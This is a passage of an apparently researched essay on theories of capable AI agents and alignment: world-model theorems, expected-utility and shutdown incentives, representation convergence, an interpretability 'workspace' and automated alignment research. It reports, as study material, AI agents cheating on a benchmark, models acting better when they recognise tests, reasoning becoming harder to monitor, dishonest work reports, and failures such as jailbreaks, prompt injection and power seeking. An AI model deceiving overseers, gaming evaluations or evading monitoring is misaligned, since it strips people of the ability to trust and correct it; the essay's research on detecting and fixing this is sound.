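Two later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. Random choice doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, though the proof for such agents requires a failure rate below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure. If the better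 of two bets wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability w has a relative loss of

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

When the two bets win 80% and 20% of the time, m is 0.3, so an agent with a loss of 7.5% picks the worse bet 10% of the time. When they win 51% and 49% of the time, an agent could always pick the worse bet and lose less than 4%. We can therefore infer what an agent knows from its success only if the tasks include bets where one side is clearly better. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

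The error bound is also weak for rare events. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the premise while treating the event as impossible, even if the event would be a disaster.

### What the theorems leave open about aims

We can infer little about an agent's aims from what it knows. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the variables in the model. The same knowledge would therefore help a system whether it aimed to cure patients or to harm them. This gives some support to Soares's claim that success at many tasks corrects a system's beliefs but not its aims, though it doesn't show that training will produce bad aims.

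Extracting a model also requires the observer to know what the agent is trying to do. Richens and colleagues relate an agent's goal, its world model and its policy. Given any two, an observer can in principle work out the third, though inferring a goal fully takes observations in several environments. The observer in the door example assumes that the robot wants to win its bets. If the robot wanted to seem less capable than it was, it could deliberately choose losing bets, and the observer would then extract a false model. He could detect the error by checking the model against the door, but he would need independent knowledge of the door to do so, and he was relying on the robot for that knowledge.

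Richens and colleagues hope that people will use extracted models to check the plans of powerful agents, which is appealing because the models become more accurate as the agents become more capable. Extracting a model requires a series of bets for each possible transition, and even their small test environment has 2,000 transitions (20 × 5 × 20). For a system that works on the internet, nobody could list all the states.

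The two theorems also require different amounts of knowledge. A robot can plan around a barometer and the weather if it knows how the pair change from one hour to the next, even if it doesn't know which affects the other. But if someone tampers with the barometer, the robot needs to know which affects the other. So an agent may be able to reach any goal in its usual surroundings but fail when those surroundings change.

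### Do capable agents maximise expected utility?

Coherence arguments try to show that competence constrains the form of an agent's aims as well as its knowledge. Representation theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Leonard Savage, show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if to maximise expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities.

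Coherence arguments give another reason to expect capable agents to obey the axioms. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. A capable agent would notice these losses and avoid them. If the argument works, it applies to every sufficiently capable system, which would matter for safety because a maximiser would have the incentive to avoid shutdown that Soares describes.

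In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports this conclusion. The axioms include completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A woman might have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a violinist, even if doctors were paid an extra £1,000 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer to be a doctor, so her preferences are incomplete.

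The standard argument is that this could cost her money. She might give up the better-paid medical job for the violin, then give up the violin for a medical job that pays £1,000 less. Thornley replies that she can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. That rule keeps her from ending up with an outcome worse than one she could have had, but she still doesn't maximise expected utility. He has proposed giving AI agents preferences like hers. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

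Wentworth and David Lorell answered that such preferences may not last. They model the agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose the next offer is equally likely to give the first member 2 points and take 1 from the second, or to do the reverse. Whichever member stood to lose would veto the offer. If they agreed beforehand to accept either offer, each could expect to gain half a point. A committee bound by many such agreements would act like an agent that maximises expected utility, with a fixed weight for each member.

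This is a reason a capable agent might change its preferences, but it doesn't prove that the agent will. The agreement works only if the agent can foresee its choices, can commit itself in advance, and has preferences that resemble those of a committee. Sami Petersen has formalised a rule like Thornley's that protects an agent with incomplete preferences from such losses. So the claim that capable agents will maximise expected utility still depends on how they came to have their preferences, which the coherence argument was meant to make irrelevant.

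Even if the claim is true, it may predict very little. An observer can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, for example one that assigns the highest value to whatever the agent does. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing which outcomes it values, and the representation theorems do not specify them.

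Richens and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption, that an agent has a world model and acts more or less consistently with it. Their method then recovers the agent's beliefs, true or false, without requiring the agent to rank every option.

### Guarantees in a world too big to model

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that includes how they learn. Theorems about learning often assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. The real world is much more complicated than any model an agent could hold, so this assumption can't be right there. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis gives a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the agent judges each action by its worst case within that range.

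A 2024 result by Kosoy concerns a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines. One machine pays out with a probability between 40% and 60%, and another with a probability between 20% and 90%. The probabilities can change from round to round within these ranges, even in ways designed to hurt the gambler, who doesn't know the ranges at first. The best anyone could guarantee is a 40% chance of a payout in each round. For certain classes of problem, Kosoy gives a strategy whose average shortfall per round from the best guarantee approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

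Within those ranges, the guarantee holds under any distribution shift, including one chosen by an adversary. It therefore avoids the weakness of theories that assume the future will resemble the past. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to a wider class of problems, including a simple form of reinforcement learning, but did not address how much computation the strategies would need. The theorems are about idealised learners, and connecting them to trained neural networks remains an open problem.

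### Is there one thing to have a theory of?

A general theory of capable agents will be of limited use if those agents have little in common. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements about AI to two views of intelligence. Realists think there is a single capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree. Pluralists think there are many different capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common scale. Legg and Hutter's formula is realist because it adds up rewards from different environments, which assumes that those rewards are comparable.

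Pluralists often cite the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions. This method works very well in a desert but would be disastrous in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist can reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem of planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the researcher's description, and that an ant and a human in their own surroundings face different problems.

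Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count every strategy that suits its surroundings as intelligent, nearly everything that has survived evolution must also count, and the word stops being useful. They suggest that pluralists compare other properties instead, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents.

The disagreement affects safety research too. Realists tend to see smooth scaling laws as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see only improvement on particular tests. Using well-behaved weak systems to help oversee stronger ones also makes more sense if both are the same kind of system, because otherwise experience with the weak ones may not apply to the stronger ones.

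Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take a position close to pluralism. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that anyone can measure it with a single number without making arbitrary choices. Whoever builds a scale must decide how much each task counts, and equally reasonable choices will give different rankings. Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because human abilities are uneven too. People learn languages easily, but they have a small working memory, are slow at arithmetic, and are much worse than dolphins at echolocation.

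They expect AI to be a strange intelligence, combining superhuman ability in some areas with poor performance in others, and sometimes brilliant insight with mistakes that few people would make. A person who can solve very hard mathematics problems can nearly always count the objects in a picture, but we shouldn't assume the same of an AI system. Error-incoherence separately measures whether the system makes the same strange mistake every time.

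A single silly error doesn't show that a system lacks great general ability. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has such ability either, because the link between those puzzles and other skills was found in humans. If a tester finds no faults on tasks that humans struggle with, the system may still have faults on other tasks.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a modest realist answer in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares intelligence to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is certainly stronger than Alexander's grandmother, though nobody can say whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might punch harder and the other lift more. The word "strength" is useful even without a perfect scale because different kinds of strength tend to go together.

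Mental abilities are correlated about as closely as physical ones. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, compared with 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. The pattern also appears in AI systems, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both parts. He attributes this to causes that affect many abilities at once. A bigger network with a better design and more data learns most things better, just as healthier people tend to have stronger arms and legs.

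This is a good answer to anyone who thinks comparisons of intelligence are meaningless. A realist can say that one system is much more capable than another, and that systems might become clever enough to improve themselves, without claiming that all minds run the same algorithm. But the answer depends on observed correlations, which can change as the systems change. A correlation of 0.72 leaves nearly half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other, and many of the language tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined didn't improve predictably with scale. Developers can also train a model heavily in mathematics and neglect other skills, which would weaken the correlation. Alexander's version of general intelligence may therefore be a weak theory too, useful for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-2 but less reliable for predicting what a much stronger system will be bad at.

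The world-model theorems avoid much of this dispute because they specify the environment and the tasks. A pluralist can accept that an agent that keeps winning bets about a door must know how often the door opens, and still doubt that the agent knows anything about engineers. She might also ask whether a very different agent would divide the world into doors, robots and engineers at all. Researchers who believe in natural abstractions, categories that almost any learner would find useful, expect that it would, but the theorems can't settle the question because they start from a given list of states.

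## Do different models develop the same internal structure?

Researchers can spend months working out how one model represents a concept before a newer model replaces it. If capable systems tend to develop the same concepts and mechanisms, much of what researchers learn from one model will apply to its successors. A method that detects deception in today's models might then need only small adjustments to work on later ones. If every system develops its own concepts, researchers will have to start again each time, with a system that is harder to understand.

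Li and colleagues trained small networks on strings of brackets and found that networks with the same design and the same data learned different rules. This is a reason not to assume that models converge on the same internal structure. But these networks had one narrow task, which several rules could solve. The argument for convergence is that fewer structures will work for a system that has to cope with much more of the world.

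### Concepts that different minds should share

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to use some of the same concepts. The standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but these details have almost no predictable effect on anything far away. A few numbers, such as the temperature and pressure, summarise what matters at a distance. A human engineer and a neural network that need to predict the gas's effects should therefore both find those numbers useful.

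*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of this idea. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the temperature that explains how molecules move. A latent is natural if it has two properties, mediation and redundancy. For two separate chunks of gas at the same temperature, mediation means that once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in the other. Redundancy means that we could work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

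Whether a latent is natural can depend on how much data each observation contains. Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Once we know which, the flips are independent, so the coin's bias has the first property. If each observation is a single flip, the bias lacks the second property, because one flip is poor evidence of it. But if each observation is a batch of 1,000 flips, guessing the bias from the majority will be wrong less than once in a billion times, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent across two such batches.

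Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two chunks of gas but explain them with different latents. Both sets of latents have the mediation property. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latents must determine its value. This is because Alice can calculate her latent from either chunk and get the same answer. Once we know Bob's latents, the two chunks are independent, so the two answers are too. But independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies, so Bob's latents leave only one possible value for Alice's.

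Conversely, only natural latents are guaranteed to translate. Bob could use a complete description of either chunk as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each chunk determines her latent, which is the redundancy property. These results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

This result is promising for anyone who hopes to find human concepts inside an AI system, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be easy to find. Bob might track every molecule and have no separate variable for temperature. Alice's concept would be a function of what he knows, but the function could be hard to find. The theorem also assumes that the two agents agree on how to divide the world into chunks. And many things have no natural latent. The heights of a brother and sister are correlated because of shared genes and upbringing, but nobody can work out those shared causes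 from either height. The theorems don't establish whether honesty or harm is a natural latent, as temperature is.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses experiments to argue for a similar idea, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and networks trained on either may learn the same model of the world that produced them.

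A network represents each input as a vector. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs each one gives similar vectors. Comparing the vectors number by number would be meaningless, because they may have different lengths and arrange their information differently. In the main test, researchers gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

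Language models that predicted text better also had internal structures more like those of vision models. The score reached only 0.16, so on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. This is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve many tasks tended to have similar representations, while weaker ones varied more. They also cite experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and the combined network still worked. In one case, the early layers had been trained on English text and the later layers on French.

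They suggest three causes. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a system that performs many tasks has fewer left. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which could lead them to the same one. However, the bracket experiments showed that the simplest solution can depend on the network's design.

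For one idealised kind of learner, Huh and colleagues can derive what the networks should converge on. The learner sees pairs of things and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or were picked at random. The best representation gives things a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose cups and saucers each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01%. The ratio is 50, and its natural logarithm is 3.9. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, the same frequencies would hold for pictures and words, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

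Real pictures and descriptions don't match so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw, and that words may fail to convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. Two models can't represent information in the same way if only one of them has access to it. Consistent with this, language and vision models had more similar representations when the captions were longer and more detailed.

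### Is the convergence real?

Later tests have challenged the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can seem more alike because of their size rather than what they have learned. Measures that compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs give higher scores to networks with longer vectors, even when the data are unrelated. Vector length also misled some researchers who compared language models with human brains. Deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other.

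To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the scores many times. They then used a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the apparent improvement becomes a decline.

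Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on the ten nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in the distances between them.

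In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) questioned whether 1,024 pictures were enough, and found that the trend with language ability weakened when they used more. The overlap itself collapsed on very large sets unless they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set. Two people might largely agree on which 10 of 1,000 photographs are most like a given photograph of a dog, but disagree on which 10 of a million are.

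Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 but the closest 0.001% of a million, so matching them is a much stricter test in the larger set. When Shi and colleagues kept the percentage fixed, the overlap was nearly stable in several of their comparisons. They also found that the correction for chance could create a false decline, because one layer that scores highly by chance in a large model raises the threshold for the best match in the whole network. This reversed an upward trend in one family of language models, but not when they compared only the middle or last layer. They therefore regard overall convergence as an open question.

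A third study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), reported that some relationships converge across the whole set of inputs as well as among close neighbours. For each model, it linked all the inputs into a tree with the shortest total length, then compared the trees. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated the evidence from neighbours.

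Models trained with different objectives may match on neighbours but not on distances because they learn the same ordering of distances on different scales. Shi and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified setting. For example, one model might place a dog at distance 1 from a wolf and 2 from a cat, while another places it at 1 and 1.4. In both, the wolf is closer. However, several of the theory's predictions failed in real networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

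The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that more capable models overlap more in which things they represent as roughly alike. This overlap could help researchers find a familiar concept in a new model, but it gives much less reason to expect a detailed map of one model's internal structure to fit another.

### A shape that researchers predicted in advance

Comparing trained models can show that they are similar, but it can't tell us what structure to expect in the next one. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues tested a theory that predicts a model's internal structure before it is trained. The theory comes from computational mechanics, which studies what an observer has to remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible.

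Imagine a machine with three hidden settings, A, B and C. At each step it prints one letter, which matches its setting 80% of the time and is each of the other two letters 10% of the time. It then has a 90% chance of keeping its setting and a 5% chance of switching to each of the others. Someone who sees only the letters can never be sure of the setting, but can calculate the probability of each one.

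At first the three settings are equally likely. If the machine prints A, their probabilities become 80%, 10% and 10%. Allowing for a possible switch changes these to 73%, 13.5% and 13.5%. If the machine then prints B, they become about 38%, 56% and 7%. The three probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain all the information in the past letters that helps predict future ones.

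Because the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each letter has a fixed rule for moving the point, which squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy. The next letter squeezes that copy again. After many letters, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. Anyone who knows how the machine works can draw this pattern without training a network.

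Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of one such process, Mess3. They recorded the running signal between the transformer's layers and looked for a two-dimensional projection of it that matched the belief states. The points formed almost the same fractal that the theory had predicted, although the training data did not include the hidden states. The match was closer when the network's loss was lower.

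Like the world-model theorems, this theory doesn't depend on the details of the network. Any system that predicts the process perfectly has to keep track of differences in the past that affect the future. This makes it a good candidate for a theory that improves as systems become more capable. But predicting the shape requires knowing the hidden process, and nobody knows the process that produces ordinary text. That process would have to include the aims and knowledge of everyone who writes, so its belief states would need more dimensions than the two in a triangle.

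### Features and a shared workspace

Researchers therefore have to look for common structure in large language models without knowing its shape in advance. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal signals into simple features, each ideally standing for one concept. Universality is the claim that different models have the same features. Huh and colleagues cite some direct evidence for it in vision models, from a study that found individual units responding to the same patterns in a range of networks.

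Sparse autoencoders make universality hard to test in language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier research in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Since two autoencoders can find different features in the same model, finding different features in two models doesn't show that the models differ.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a larger structure that several of the company's models share. They found a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and also uses for silent reasoning. They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which many separate brain processes share information through a common hub. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

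They found the workspace with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It calculates how a tiny change in the running signal at one layer would affect the probability of each token, immediately or later in the text. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a direction in the signal for every token in the model's vocabulary. When the signal points strongly in the "spider" direction, the model is in a state that would usually make it more likely to output "spider" at some point, even if it never does in this case.

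In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In another, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence.

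The workspace typically held only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's representation. But when the researchers swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. When they swapped the rest instead, at the same strength, this happened only 5% of the time. When they suppressed the workspace, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

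The theory also led to a correct prediction about behaviour. If a model reasons with things it might say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

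Such a structure would be very useful for safety if every capable model had one. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model recognised a test, and removing those representations could bring out bad behaviour not otherwise seen. This offers a way to check for the problem OpenAI and Apollo Research encountered, where a model looks better behaved than it is because it recognises the test.

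There is still little evidence that different models develop the same workspace. Gurnee and colleagues did most of their work on Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are also Anthropic models. They also found the workspace in a model that had completed only the first stage of training, so later training can't be its only cause. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This suggests that the method isn't limited to Claude, but one small example can't show that the whole structure is the same. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how the workspace changes with model size. Smaller models might have a smaller one, a less reliable one or none.

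### Would shared structure last?

Models may also resemble each other because people build them in similar ways. Most large language models use the same basic architecture and learn from overlapping collections of text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Comparing vision models with language models partly avoids this problem, but people also choose what to photograph and how to describe it. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments might develop other concepts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the choice of test inputs matters too, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives.

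*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that two models' vectors could be correlated without representing the same things. It therefore calls for evidence about how each system uses its representations to do tasks. The workspace experiments provide such evidence, because changing a representation changed what the model did, but they examined each model separately. A stronger test of universality would be to use experiments on one model to predict the effect of changing a representation in another.

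Convergence among AI systems also doesn't guarantee that they will keep converging on human concepts. Language models became better at predicting human reading times until they had trained on about 2 billion words, and then got worse. Very capable systems could similarly come to resemble each other more while resembling us less. In the history of science, new theories have sometimes preserved older ideas and sometimes discarded them. General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, which still works as an approximation in ordinary conditions. But when chemists accepted Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen, they dropped the concept of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release.

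The theorem about natural latents gives some reason to expect the first outcome, but only where humans and the AI system make the same predictions. A system that is much better at predicting the world will make some predictions that differ from ours, and the theorem does not guarantee that we will share the concepts that depend on them. A system that does share our concepts may still have different aims.

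Finally, people may lose the ability to see structures that are still there. The easiest way to follow a model's reasoning has been to read what it writes before it answers, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that this reasoning was harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. That finding is based largely on tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. The Jacobian lens doesn't depend on written reasoning, but it may miss well-practised tasks, which seem to bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might bypass it too if training had reinforced the habit enough. They therefore recommend using the lens alongside other tools, and don't claim that it would always reveal a dangerous plan.

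## Can safety be kept by small steps without a general theory?

Safety may not require a theory that holds for far more capable systems. A developer who increases capability in small steps only has to predict how the next model will differ from the present one. She can test the new model, correct it and then use it to help check its successor. This could keep every model in the chain safe, including later ones that the people who started it could never have understood.

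### Dividing the leap

Some critics used this argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. One took the book's main point to be that we can't predict what AI systems will do once they have much more power and many more options than they had in training. The critic agreed that this is true of a single large leap but denied that anyone has to make one.

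Suppose superintelligent systems were building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. People couldn't oversee the work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could, and an even weaker one could have overseen the training of that overseer. The chain leads back to an AI not much cleverer than we are, which people would have to align themselves. The critic thought an AI that people could trust with year-long research tasks would probably be enough to start the chain.

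One worry is that dividing a huge distribution shift into small steps doesn't make the total shift any smaller. The critic answers that oversight grows along with the systems, because more capable models do more work that is hard for people to check but can also do more of the checking.

### The arithmetic of twenty steps

Suppose it takes 20 steps to get from today's models to a superintelligence, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If each step had a 98% chance, it would be about 67%.

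Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if the risk of a step falls faster than its size. If 20 steps each carry a 1% risk, the chance that all are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Replacing them with 40 half-sized steps that each carry half the risk leaves the chance at about 0.82 (0.995⁴⁰). If halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, the chance rises to 0.90.

Correction between steps helps more. Let f be the chance that a step introduces a dangerous fault and c the share of such faults that people or AI systems catch and repair before the next step. The chance that n steps are all safe is then

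(1 − f(1 − c))ⁿ

With f = 0.01, c = 0.9 and n = 20, this comes to 0.98, assuming the checks keep working. If they catch 90% of faults in the first ten steps but none in the last ten, because the models have learned to evade them, the figure falls to 0.90.

The calculation fails if all the models share a hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that will eventually cause a disaster and that no check can detect, because the checking models have it too. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88, and more checks of the same kind can't raise it above 0.90. A run of safe steps may not lower the 10% estimate either. If the flaw does no harm until the fifteenth step, the first 14 steps are just as likely to be safe with it as without it.

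Dependence between steps is dangerous when it makes checks fail together, but it can also raise the chance that every step is safe. If the same facts decided whether each step was safe, all 20 would be safe with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.82 if the steps were independent.

### Does one step prepare a system for the next?

The critic also assumes that a system able to align its successor will have learned something that still applies one step later. Another participant in the debate doubted this, because people who expect to align AI gradually tend to picture alignment as experience in handling thousands of awkward cases correctly. Stopping a model from inventing facts makes it a better overseer in general, but doesn't obviously help it deal with flattery. Learning to follow accounting rules may teach an AI little about how to build a Dyson sphere without seizing power.

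Computer security is a discouraging comparison. Engineers have fixed security holes in software for decades, but the number of holes hasn't fallen steadily toward zero, because new features bring new ones. Similarly, more capable models have more ways to misbehave.

A step that looks small on the usual measures may still have large effects. In Pan and colleagues' simulated traffic, a somewhat larger network learned to raise its reward by never joining the motorway. So a developer who wants to take small steps has to limit growth in computing power or test scores and also watch for new strategies and opportunities.

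### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues began to test one link of the chain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using weak language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They had a weak model label examples, then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The tasks involved language, chess and predicting which answers people would prefer.

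The strong models consistently did better than their teachers. One likely reason is that a strong model already has most of the ability it needs, so the labels mainly serve to specify the task. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained with a teacher at roughly GPT-2's level and an extra loss term that reinforced its own confident answers. However, ordinary fine-tuning left the students far short of their full ability, and Burns and colleagues warned that existing human-feedback methods might work poorly for superhuman models.

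The same researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score for the student − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 70% but could reach 80% with perfect labels, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents trying to improve on these methods. Two human researchers first spent seven days on four promising techniques and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small open models on chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing their results, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but their second-best worsened performance on coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model,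 it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only this method and used simple scoring.

Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. This would have raised the score without showing whether weak supervisors can guide strong models. The researchers caught this and disqualified it.

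### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In a broader study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its training |
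| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has the information to know is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
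| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method in writing before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and a separate program scored it. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

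The score combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so agents couldn't neglect any of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on the third would score 0%, compared with 60% under an ordinary average.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This suggests that it is risky for developers to rely on a single measure of safety from one generation to the next.

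The agents beat the best ideas of 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures that people had made proposals for. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

Another experiment came closer to the small-steps proposal, because the weaker model did the aligning. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On an index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and found one, with about 2,400 examples, that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

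This is encouraging evidence about one small step. But the early Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the 65% comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if the resulting model had to align its successor, and that successor had to align the next model.

The researchers later gave their report a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The report points out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so half-hour experiments can't reveal them. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. The checks on general ability covered only mathematics, college-level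 knowledge and following instructions, so the training may have damaged other abilities.

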